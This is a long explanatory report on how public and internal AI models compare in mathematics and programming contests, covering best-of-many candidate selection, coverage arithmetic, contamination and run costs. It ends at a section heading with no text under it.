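# Can public AI models match the best contest-solving systems, and what does choosing the best of many solutions cost?

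## The contests, the kinds of access and the idea of choosing among many solutions

Since 2022, AI laboratories have used mathematics and programming contests to demonstrate what their newest systems can do. Contests suit this purpose because outside experts write the problems and human contestants' scores provide a scale. Usually only the laboratory can run the system, which combines an unreleased model, some software around it, and an amount of computation that the laboratory often does not disclose. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming championship in Tokyo. It solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists in the algorithm division solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

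A win like that shows that a machine can do the task, but not how soon people outside the laboratory can do the same with a model they can buy or download, or how much they would have to pay. The answers depend largely on what counts as a public model and on how many attempts a system makes before submitting one.

### The contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for secondary-school students, first held in 1959. Contestants face six problems over two days, three in each session of four and a half hours. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each problem earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42. Solutions must be complete proofs, and team leaders and markers from the host country agree on each score. About half the contestants receive medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes. According to the IMO, only a few of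 the 600 or more contestants solve all six problems in a given year, and sometimes none do.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest in programming. It has two five-hour sessions with three problems in each. Each problem is worth 100 points, so a perfect score is 600. Problems are divided into subtasks, which typically require the same program under easier or harder conditions. A contestant's score on a problem is the sum of their best results on each subtask, even if those results came from different programs. For example, if one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the grading system reports the subtask scores after each one.

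At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each university team of three has one computer and five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem that the team later solves. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and the top four teams won gold.

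AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 finalists to each division of its World Tour Finals. The algorithm division asks for exact solutions to five problems in seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists them at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, with a five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt. The heuristic division has one open-ended problem, such as a scheduling or packing task, and contestants compete to find the best solution. They may resubmit every five minutes without penalty, but the final ranking uses inputs on which they have not been scored before, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*.

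These details matter for a system that can write thousands of solutions. At the IOI, a system can submit 50 programs per problem for scoring and use the scores to help find a good one. An ICPC team can also keep trying, but failed attempts add penalty time. An IMO contestant submits one solution per problem and learns the mark afterwards, so a system that has written a hundred proofs must decide on its own which of them is sound.

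### Why the problems have to be new

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where old contest problems appear with their solutions. A high score on an old contest may therefore reflect memory, a problem researchers call contamination. A new contest avoids this because a model finished before the problems were published cannot have trained on them. It helps that the IMO asks for problems that no other competition has used and requires its juries to keep them secret until the contest is over.

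In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a short-answer exam used in selecting the US olympiad team. They used human results to correct for any change in difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than expected after this correction, and one scored nearly 60 points higher.

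Even new contest problems may resemble material a model saw in training. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems, mostly the easier ones. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a problem is new but follows a pattern so common in the training text that a model can skip the intended reasoning.

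A more serious difficulty in measuring how fast public models catch up is that they may have been trained on the contest problems. The laboratory runs its system at the time of the contest, on unseen problems, but the public model that matches its score often comes out months later, after the problems and solutions have gone online. The model's stated knowledge cutoff does not rule this out. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the date usually refers to the first and largest stage of training, and developers can add newer material in later stages. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a strict remedy, a sealed exam for which developers submit their models before anyone releases the problems. Without such an exam, the best check is to test the public model on next year's contest.

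### Reasoning models and three levels of access

Most of these models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they give an answer. Developers measure this text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and charge for them even when the user never sees the working. The working also makes a large difference to results. On the February 2025 HMMT, a student tournament, Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 scored under 10%, and that scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived. The computation used while solving a problem is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

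People outside a laboratory may have one of three relations to such a model:

- **Internal.** Only the developer can run the system. In September 2026 OpenAI credited a proof about the equations of fluid flow to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", a model it sells, in words that Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quoted.
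- **Public through a service.** Anyone can send the model a problem and pay by the token, but it runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can limit its use, change it or withdraw it.
- **Open-weight.** Anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run them on their own or rented hardware. They can also train the model further, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

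The last two are both "publicly available", but the gap in performance between them depends on the contest. When Balunovic and colleagues tested public models on the 2025 IMO, the best one sold through a service, GPT-5, scored 16 of 42 points, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.9. On four short-answer contests from the same year, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% at about $4.83 per contest, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 89.3% at about $0.21. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were generally less than a year behind the leading closed ones, whose parameters their developers do not release.

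A contest system also includes software around the model, called a harness, which prompts the model, runs its programs and tracks its attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher described the 2026 AtCoder winner as a model with a small harness for using more test-time compute. He called the model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was due for release that week. The public could therefore buy a similar model within days, but it did not come with the harness or the computing budget. Outsiders can build their own harnesses. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, combined several frontier models in one agent and won an AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 human participants.

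### Choosing one solution from many

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it produces a different attempt each time it is given the same problem. In best-of-many selection, which papers call best-of-N, the harness has the model write many complete solutions, or candidates, and a selector chooses which to submit. The selector can be a vote if the answer is a number. For programs it can be a set of tests, and for proofs it is often another run of a model. In the IMO trial by Balunovic and colleagues, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament.

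Why bother with so many? Suppose each candidate has probability p of being correct, and that the candidates are independent. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Papers usually report coverage as pass@k, where k is the number of candidates. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the probability that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so coverage is about 63%. With 300 attempts, it rises to about 95%.

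| Chance that one candidate is correct | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 300 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

For small p there is a convenient rule of thumb: 1/p candidates give about 63% coverage, and 3/p give about 95%.

Real candidates are not independent. They come from the same model, and if that model lacks the key idea for a problem, it will probably lack it on the next hundred attempts too. Fifty failures in a row therefore suggest that p is much lower than assumed. Some harnesses also show the model its earlier attempts, so later attempts depend on them by design.

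Using a model's average success rate over a whole contest as p is a related mistake. Because each extra attempt at a problem adds less than the one before, this overstates coverage unless all the problems are equally hard. The average mixes problems that the model nearly always solves with others that it almost never does. If six problems were certain and six impossible, the average would be 50%, but the total would stay at six however many candidates the model wrote. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained at the chip company NVIDIA solved 51% of the 2025 ICPC problems on an average single attempt. If p were 51% on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve an average of 11.99 of the 12. The model actually solved 8.6 on average with ten submissions per problem, picked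 from up to 200 candidates, and levelled off at about 9.4 after further rounds.

Coverage, even when measured accurately, can exceed the contest score, because the correct candidate still has to be selected. The same NVIDIA model averaged 291 of 600 points on the 2025 IOI problems with one attempt. Taking the best result on every subtask from 200 attempts would have given it 461, above the gold threshold of 438.3. But when the harness had to choose ten of up to 200 candidates to submit, before seeing any scores, the result was 361, leaving a selection gap of 100 points. Ficek and colleagues closed this gap by feeding the scores back to the model over five rounds. They reached 468 within the limit of 50 submissions, but used up to five times as many candidates.

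An earlier NVIDIA experiment on the same contest shows how much a selector can contribute. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 candidates for each subtask. Submitting 50 per problem at random scored 300 points, and submitting the 50 that a more careful selector preferred scored 447. They also found that the selection gap widened as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to include a correct program, but it also includes more wrong ones.

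### What a run costs

The price of such a run follows from a simple identity:

cost per problem = candidates × tokens per candidate × price per token + cost of selection

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, generating 100 candidate solutions of 50,000 tokens each uses five million tokens and costs $50 per problem, before selection. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is correct. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 candidates, which triples the cost to $150.

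The identity also explains why the cheapest model per token may not be the cheapest way to solve a problem. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p candidates, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many. If its solutions are the same length and its price per token is a fifth as high, it costs twice as much overall. When p is practically zero, a lower price per token can't make up for the number of candidates needed.

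Choosing among candidate solutions can take as many tokens as writing them. Samadi and colleagues used about 7.3 billion tokens to write their candidates, roughly 37,000 for each, and another 7.3 billion to rank them. A selector that runs the programs on tests uses few tokens or none, but someone has to supply good tests.

Internal systems usually have no published price per token. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running its internal model had used about 300 billion output tokens on a set of mathematical problems, including the one about fluid flow. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. OpenAI's own expense could be well above or below that. Astra is also a different and weaker model, so a customer using it might need many more tokens to find the same proof, if it could find it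 at all.

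## Laboratory systems in programming contests, from AlphaCode to the 2026 AtCoder finals

Programming suits best-of-many selection better than most subjects because a computer can run every candidate program and discard those that give wrong answers. DeepMind and OpenAI built their first contest systems around this advantage. They generated thousands of programs, most of them useless, and put much of their engineering into picking the few to submit. As the models improved, the laboratories needed fewer candidates and simpler selectors. Their published accounts show this clearly up to early 2025. For later contests, OpenAI and Google have released scores but not the number of candidates or the amount of computation.

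### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to do about as well as a typical entrant in programming contests. Its models, the largest with 41 billion parameters, were trained on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 candidate programs per problem on their test set and up to a million on another set, but allowed only ten submissions per problem. To vary the candidates, they asked for half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

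The harness first ran each candidate on the sample tests, the few examples of input and correct output in a problem statement, and discarded any that failed. A program that fails one of these tests is almost certainly wrong. This filtering removed about 99% of the candidates, and all of them on roughly a tenth of the problems.

That still left around 1,000 of every 100,000 programs, many of them the same solution written in different ways. To avoid submitting the same solution several times, the harness grouped the programs by behaviour. A separate model generated new inputs for the problem, and the harness ran the remaining programs on them. It put programs with identical outputs into one cluster, which didn't require knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because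 programs can be wrong in many ways, whereas correct ones tend to behave alike and so form larger clusters.

With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved 16.4% of the test problems from 1,000 candidates, 25.4% from 10,000 and 29.6% from 100,000. These gains depended on how the ten submissions were chosen. When Li and colleagues picked them at random, generating more candidates made no difference. Even with filtering and clustering, there was still a large gap between the share of problems for which AlphaCode generated a correct solution and the share for which it submitted one.

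They also found that the solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each further gain of a few percentage points took about ten times as many candidates. Better models gained more from each tenfold increase, so they could match weaker ones with far fewer candidates, as happened over the next three years.

Li and colleagues also simulated entering ten contests from December 2021 on Codeforces, a site that runs weekly programming contests. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of entrants, near the middle, and it mostly solved the easier problems. Each simulation assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips, split evenly between two types, ran for the whole contest. A two-hour contest would therefore use 15,000 chip-hours.

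AlphaCode 2, from December 2023, used Google's Gemini Pro model as its base. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it generated a million candidates per problem in the evaluation. Filtering left about 50,000 on average, and the harness kept the ten largest clusters. A new component, the scoring model, was another version of Gemini Pro trained to rate programs from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to be correct. The harness submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster.

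On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and ranked above an estimated 85% of entrants. It matched the original's million-candidate result with about 100 candidates. Between 100 and a million candidates, its solve rate rose by four or five percentage points for each tenfold increase. Google DeepMind described the system as "too costly to operate at scale", but gave no cost.

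### OpenAI at the 2024 Informatics Olympiad

OpenAI took a similar approach with o1-ioi, its entry at the 2024 IOI. It started from o1, the company's first reasoning model, and trained it further on programming problems. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe a harness that OpenAI had fitted closely to the IOI's rules:

1. Because the IOI scores each subtask separately, the harness split every problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 candidates for each. (Elsewhere in the paper, 10,000 is the number for a whole problem.)
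2. The model wrote programs that produced 256 random test inputs per subtask, and other programs that checked whether those inputs were valid. The harness ran the candidates on the inputs and clustered them by their outputs.
3. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function, the sample tests and any errors on the generated inputs. Each submission from a cluster lowered that cluster's score. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
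4. It submitted programs for one subtask after another, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it used that solution to reject candidates for broader versions of the same problem.

With a limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selector added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selector, the score was 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the harness lost about 149 points by failing to select them within the 50-submission limit.

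OpenAI later ran a version of its next model, o3, on the same six problems. This time it gave the model each problem whole and generated 1,024 candidates. It chose submissions by a single rule, taking the 50 candidates on which the model had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, enough for gold within the normal submission limit. Because o3 did not compete live, its score is weaker evidence than o1-ioi's. However, El-Kishky and colleagues report that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search of the data found none of the problems.

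Such a crude selector could work partly because o3 did much of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. AlphaCode and o1-ioi had relied on the harness for such comparisons.

Codeforces ratings, which work much like chess ratings, give a rough idea of how much the model and the selector each contributed. In simulated contests, o1-ioi reached 1807 on its own, 2092 when the harness rejected programs that failed the sample tests, and 2214 with full selection. o3 reached 2724 without filtering or selection. The selector added about 400 points to o1-ioi's rating, and replacing both the model and the selector with o3 added another 510. El-Kishky and colleagues give no hardware or cost figures for either system.

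### General-purpose models at the 2025 contests

For the 2025 IOI, OpenAI replaced its contest-trained model with a group of general-purpose reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, the strongest was the internal model that had recently reached gold-medal level at the IMO. The harness used another model and a simple rule to choose which solutions to submit. Under the same time and submission limits as the contestants, the system ranked sixth against 330 humans. In a year, OpenAI had risen from the 49th percentile to the 98th while removing most of its hand-built selection process. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that by 2026 the model alone might do better than any harness his team could devise.

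OpenAI then solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the best university team solved 11. The system had the same PDF and the same five hours as the students, and an official ICPC judge graded its programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. It could compile and test its code but had no internet access. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions, for a total of 20. The eight rejected programs would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's score, but this would not have changed the ranking, since no team had solved as many problems.

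GPT-5, which was already public, and an experimental internal model wrote the solutions. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, and the internal model solved the twelfth. This is the closest any of these contests came to a direct comparison between a public model and an internal system. But the internal model also chose which solutions to submit, so it is unclear whether a customer using GPT-5 alone would have picked the right program for all 11.

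Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the system chose its answers with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI wrote no special software for the contest, but each model may still have made more than one attempt. Two models generated solutions and one of them selected among the results, which is best-of-many selection with a model as the selector. OpenAI has not disclosed how many solutions the models generated.

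Google entered an advanced version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model in the same finals. It started ten minutes after the human teams and solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that no university team solved. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that its combined time of 677 minutes would have placed it second among the teams. The version available to the public was different from the one that competed. Breuer (2025) noted in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan could already use a "lightweight version" of the model.

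In AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, OpenAI's model ran for ten hours without help and led early on but finished second to the programmer known as Psyho, The Decoder reported.

### AtCoder and the Informatics Olympiad in 2026

An OpenAI system won AtCoder's algorithm final in July 2026, taking part as an exhibition at an event OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems for the maximum of 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, the combined value of the two easiest problems and one of the two hardest.

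The contest was harder for the system than the earlier AtCoder contests in OpenAI's tests, where it had usually solved everything in under an hour. It solved the first three problems at a similar pace, but after two hours it had made several failed attempts at the last two. It solved one of them after about three hours and the other later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before, and that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the set.

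Psyho, who followed the contest on X, remarked that the AI used to either solve a problem quickly or get nowhere, and that this was no longer the case. If that is right, the computing budget matters more than it used to. Running the system for longer would have achieved little under the old pattern, but a system that can solve a problem in its third hour needs a budget that lets it run that long. OpenAI did not say how many copies of the model ran or for how long.

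NVIDIA disclosed much more about its run at the IOI a month later. Ficek and colleagues used a model with 550 billion parameters, which they had trained further on another open-weight model's solutions to contest problems. It scored 535.4 points. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system worked under the contestants' time, internet and submission limits, but the run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. NVIDIA plans to release the model's parameters, so outsiders with the hardware may be able to repeat the run.

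The system ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once. It again used five rounds of ten submissions per problem, with 200 candidates in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, for a total of 1,800. The selector for the last round looked much like the one OpenAI had built in 2024. The model wrote programs to generate and check test inputs, the harness ran every candidate on 100 valid inputs, and a script also written by the model ranked the results.

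Because each IOI session lasts only five hours, Ficek and colleagues judged that generating more candidates was worth making their model weaker. They stored its parameters at lower precision and changed some other settings, which made it 3.7 times as fast but reduced its average score for a single attempt on the 2025 IOI problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

It is harder to tell how much the larger final round helped. A simpler version with 200 candidates in every round, run five times after the contest, averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was about 14 points above that average but well within the range, so luck could explain the difference. The lowest-scoring run would have finished just below the top human.

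### Fewer candidates, but longer ones

The number of candidates per problem fell from a million to about a thousand, but the cost of these runs may not have fallen with it, because the candidates became much longer. AlphaCode could write at most 768 tokens per candidate, so 100,000 candidates came to no more than 77 million tokens per problem. NVIDIA's model averaged about 84,000 tokens per candidate on the 2025 IOI problems, nearly all of it reasoning rather than the final program. At that length, the 1,800 candidates it wrote for each problem in 2026 would come to about 150 million tokens, roughly twice AlphaCode's maximum for more than 50 times as many candidates.

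| System | Contest | Candidates per problem | Selector | Computation disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | Codeforces, 2021 (simulated) | 100,000 to 1 million in its main tests | Sample tests, clusters | 7,500 chips for each contest |
| AlphaCode 2 | Codeforces (simulated) | 1 million | Sample tests, clusters, scoring model | None |
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 10,000, or 10,000 per subtask | Generated tests, clusters, scoring function, tuned rules | None |
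| o3 | IOI 2024 (afterwards) | 1,024 | Most computation used | None |
| OpenAI's general models | IOI 2025 | Undisclosed | A model and a simple rule | None |
| GPT-5 and an internal model | ICPC 2025 | Undisclosed | The internal model | None |
| OpenAI's system | AtCoder 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| NVIDIA's system | IOI 2026 | 1,800 | Judge's scores, clusters, generated tests | Up to 760 processors |

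OpenAI may have used the same approach as NVIDIA or a very different one. Even a small harness like the one at AtCoder can start thousands of long attempts.

### From the contest system to the product

At OpenAI, the gap between the contest model and the public one has become small. GPT-5 was already on sale when it solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, and the AtCoder model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which customers could buy within days. The gap was larger at the 2025 IOI, where the strongest model was internal, and at Google, where subscribers had a lighter version. Public models also differ greatly from each other. On Vals AI's test of IOI problems, Muse Spark 1.2 ranks 43rd with 21.78%, and Mercury 2.5 ranks 46th with 2.44%.

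Contest systems also get feedback from a judge. When the ICPC judge rejected OpenAI's first eight programs for the hardest problem, each rejection showed that the system needed to try again. The IOI's subtask scores provide more detailed feedback. When Ficek and colleagues fed these scores back to an earlier version of their large model, its average on the 2025 problems rose from 343.9 points after one round of submissions to 502.0 after five. A customer with a new programming problem usually has no judge with hidden tests, and must write good tests or trust the model's own checks.

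The remaining difference is the budget, which outsiders know little about. OpenAI has not published how many candidate solutions, tokens or processors it used, or how much it spent, for its 2025 IOI and ICPC entries or its AtCoder win. Google has not published any of these figures for its ICPC entry. Someone who bought access to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 could have written a small harness, but they would have had to guess whether matching the AtCoder result took ten attempts per problem or ten thousand.

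## o3-preview against open models on 50 hidden problems

In March 2025 the AIMO Prize, a fund that supports openly shared AI for mathematics, tested o3-preview, an internal OpenAI model, on 50 unpublished olympiad problems. Teams using open-weight models were competing on the same problems at the time. The OpenAI model ran at three levels of test-time compute, so the results also give some idea of how much of its lead came from using more compute. The AIMO Prize published the results on 5 September 2025 in *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

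### The prize and its problems

XTX Markets, a trading firm, founded the AIMO Prize with $10 million. According to the Oxford Mathematical Institute, $5 million of this is a grand prize for the first publicly shared model that can win a gold medal at the IMO. Smaller progress prizes reward steps towards that goal. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reported that the team Numina won the first of these in 2024, on problems at the level of intermediate school competitions.

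The second competition had harder problems, at the level of national olympiads. It ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, until the spring of 2025. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer could mark it. Teams uploaded their systems, and Kaggle ran them offline for up to five hours on four L4 chips, a modest type of NVIDIA processor. The teams never saw the problems, only their score on one set of 50, and Kaggle awarded the prizes based on a second set. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how the company's team, NemoSkills, worked around the clock, with members in the United States submitting a system each evening and colleagues in Europe and Armenia taking over once the score arrived. NemoSkills won $262,144 with 34 correct answers on the second set.

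The AIMO Prize tested o3-preview on the first set of problems. The risk of contamination was low because the problems were new and unpublished, and OpenAI had already demonstrated the model in December 2024. But testing an internal model sends the problems to its developer's computers, so testing a later model from the same developer with equally low risk would require a new set.

OpenAI never put o3-preview, the system that the AIMO Prize tested, on general sale. The o3 that it released in April 2025 was a different model, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning test. On the first version of that test, o3-preview had scored 75.7% at its low setting, and the released o3 scored 53% at medium.

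### The scores

| System | Setting or hardware | Correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low compute | 43 |
| o3-preview | Medium compute | 46 |
| o3-preview | High compute, top-ranked answer | 47 |
| o3-preview | High compute, counting second-ranked answers | 50 |
| NemoSkills | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 33 |
| NemoSkills | Eight H100 chips | 35 |
| imagination-research | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 34 |
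| imagination-research | Eight H100 chips | 35 |
| Five open systems combined | | 38 |
| All 2,000-plus teams combined | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 47 |

imagination-research, a team from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, came second in the competition. The H100 is a much more powerful chip than the L4, but eight of them added only one or two correct answers to either team's score.

Differences of one or two problems mean little on a test this size. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026), a competitor in the next AIMO contest, reports running one unchanged system 21 times on a set of 50 problems. Its scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If the 2025 systems varied about as much, chance could easily explain the difference between o3-preview's 46 and 47, or between NemoSkills' 33 and 35, but would be unlikely to explain the difference between 43 and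 35.

The open teams may have had a small advantage because they saw their scores on this first set for months and kept whatever worked. imagination-research dropped from 34 on the first set to 31 on the second, as one would expect if some of its choices suited the first set by luck. However, NemoSkills rose from 33 to 34.

The 47 for all teams combined looks like parity with o3-preview's best single-answer score, but it is a form of coverage: a problem counts if any team got it right. Nobody could have submitted those 47 answers without knowing which team to trust on each problem. Guessing also inflates the figure. If 2,000 teams each guessed at random among 1,000 possible answers, the chance that at least one would be right is

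1 − (999/1,000)^2,000 ≈ 86%

Real wrong answers tend to cluster on a few tempting values rather than fall at random, so the true effect is probably smaller. The organisers of the third competition widened the range to 100,000 possible answers, which would cut the same chance to about 2%.

### Why the high setting has two scores

At the high setting, o3-preview used a sample-and-rank step, in which the model wrote many solutions to each problem and a learned scoring function ranked them by how likely they were to be correct. The system gave the top-ranked answer, which was correct on 47 of the 50 problems. On the other three, the correct answer was ranked second.

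So the model had found the right answer to all 50 problems, but the selector put it second on three of them. Someone who can check both answers, perhaps by substituting each into an equation, would get all 50. The second answer would also count at the ICPC, where teams may resubmit. With one answer per problem and no way to check it, the score is 47. Nitarach describes the test as showing that commercial models solved 50 of 50 with enough compute. That is true only if second answers count, and the open-model score of 34 he compares it with allowed one answer per problem.

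Most open teams chose answers by majority vote, which takes less computation. Voting is reliable only when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A on 45% of attempts, the correct answer B on 35%, and another wrong answer C on 20%. A single attempt is right 35% of the time, and eight attempts include B at least once with probability 1 − 0.65^8, or about 97%. But as the number of votes grows, A wins almost every time and the chance of submitting B falls towards zero, so the extra computation makes the result worse than a single attempt. A ranker that scores the solutions themselves can still put B first.

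NemoSkills trained a selector of this kind, called GenSelect, which shows a model summaries of several solutions and asks it to pick the best. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) reports that simply prompting a reasoning model to do this gave modest gains over voting. To train a better selector, the team had the open-weight model QwQ-32B choose from groups of 2 to 16 solutions, each with at least one right and one wrong. In a test with the team's 14-billion-parameter model, GenSelect compared up to 16 solutions at a time, and a vote among eight such choices decided the answer. GenSelect became unstable with more than 32 solutions because they no longer fit in one prompt. OpenAI and its open competitors were both working on selection in early 2025, but OpenAI has not published how its ranker worked or how many solutions it ranked here.

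### How much of the lead was computing power?

The AIMO Prize argued that the gap is much smaller once compute is counted. It put the cost of o3-preview's low setting at just under $1 per problem and compared its score of 43 with the 38 that five open systems achieved together, a gap of five.

The comparison is generous to the open side, since the 38 comes from combining five systems and the 43 from one. The best single open system scored 35 on the eight H100 chips, eight fewer than o3-preview at its cheapest. (The AIMO Prize's article gives this difference as seven points, but its own scores are 43 and 35.)

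The open runs and o3-preview's low setting probably cost within a few multiples of each other. OpenAI's hardware is unknown, so the runs can only be compared by money, and the comparison is rough because it sets chip rent against an estimated charge for an unreleased model. The low setting cost just under $1 per problem, or just under $50 for the whole set. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour for each H100, $50 would pay for eight of them for about two hours. Kaggle's allowance of four L4 chips for five hours comes to $20 at an illustrative $1 per chip-hour, or 40 cents per problem.

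On these figures, the AIMO Prize is right that the gap narrows. o3-preview's best single-answer score beat the best Kaggle run by 13 problems, 47 to 34, and the lead falls to eight when o3-preview runs cheaply and the open models get better chips. But even at a similar price, o3-preview keeps most of its lead, and eight problems out of 50 is still a large gap.

Simon Frieder, who helps to run the competition, said in a 2025 talk that open models were rapidly closing the gap wherever researchers agree on how to measure progress (Frieder (2025), in *AIMO Remarks*). A single test at one date can't confirm that trend, but the next AIMO competition provides some evidence for it.

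### What the high setting may have cost

The AIMO Prize gave a cost only for the low setting. The best public evidence on the high setting's cost comes from ARC Prize, which tested o3-preview in December 2024. In each of its puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in a pair into the second. François Chollet reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

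| o3-preview on ARC-AGI | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | about 330,000 | about 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle, first estimate | $20 | about $3,400 (implied) |
| Cost per puzzle, revised in 2025 | $200 | about $30,000 |

The high setting used about 172 times as much computation as the low one, mainly because it generated about 170 times as many samples. Each sample was about 55,000 tokens in both settings. OpenAI also sampled 1,024 candidates per problem when it ran a version of o3 on the 2024 IOI. ARC Prize did not publish a dollar figure for the high setting at first, but 172 times the low setting's $20 is about $3,400.

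Then in spring 2025 the estimates rose tenfold. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* (2025) reported that ARC Prize now thought the high setting might have cost around $30,000 per puzzle. The number of tokens had not changed. The first estimate works out at about $60 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had since started selling o1-pro at $600 per million, and ARC Prize considered that price a closer guide to what o3-preview really cost. Both estimates are based on another model's price because OpenAI never set one for o3-preview.

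These figures may not apply to the AIMO test, even though the settings have the same names. At $60 per million tokens, $1 buys fewer than 17,000 tokens, less than a third of one average ARC sample, and ARC's low setting used six samples. Either the AIMO low setting was much smaller, or the AIMO Prize assumed a much lower price per token.

If AIMO's high setting also used about 172 times as much computation as its low one, it cost around $170 per problem, or $8,500 for the set. If it matched ARC's high setting, it cost between $3,400 and $30,000 per problem, or $170,000 to $1.5 million for the set. Moving from low to high raised the single-answer score only from 43 to 47, so even at the lowest estimate, each extra problem solved cost about $2,000. The medium setting had already reached 46, but the AIMO Prize did not give its cost.

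### AIMO 3: open models find the answers but don't always pick them

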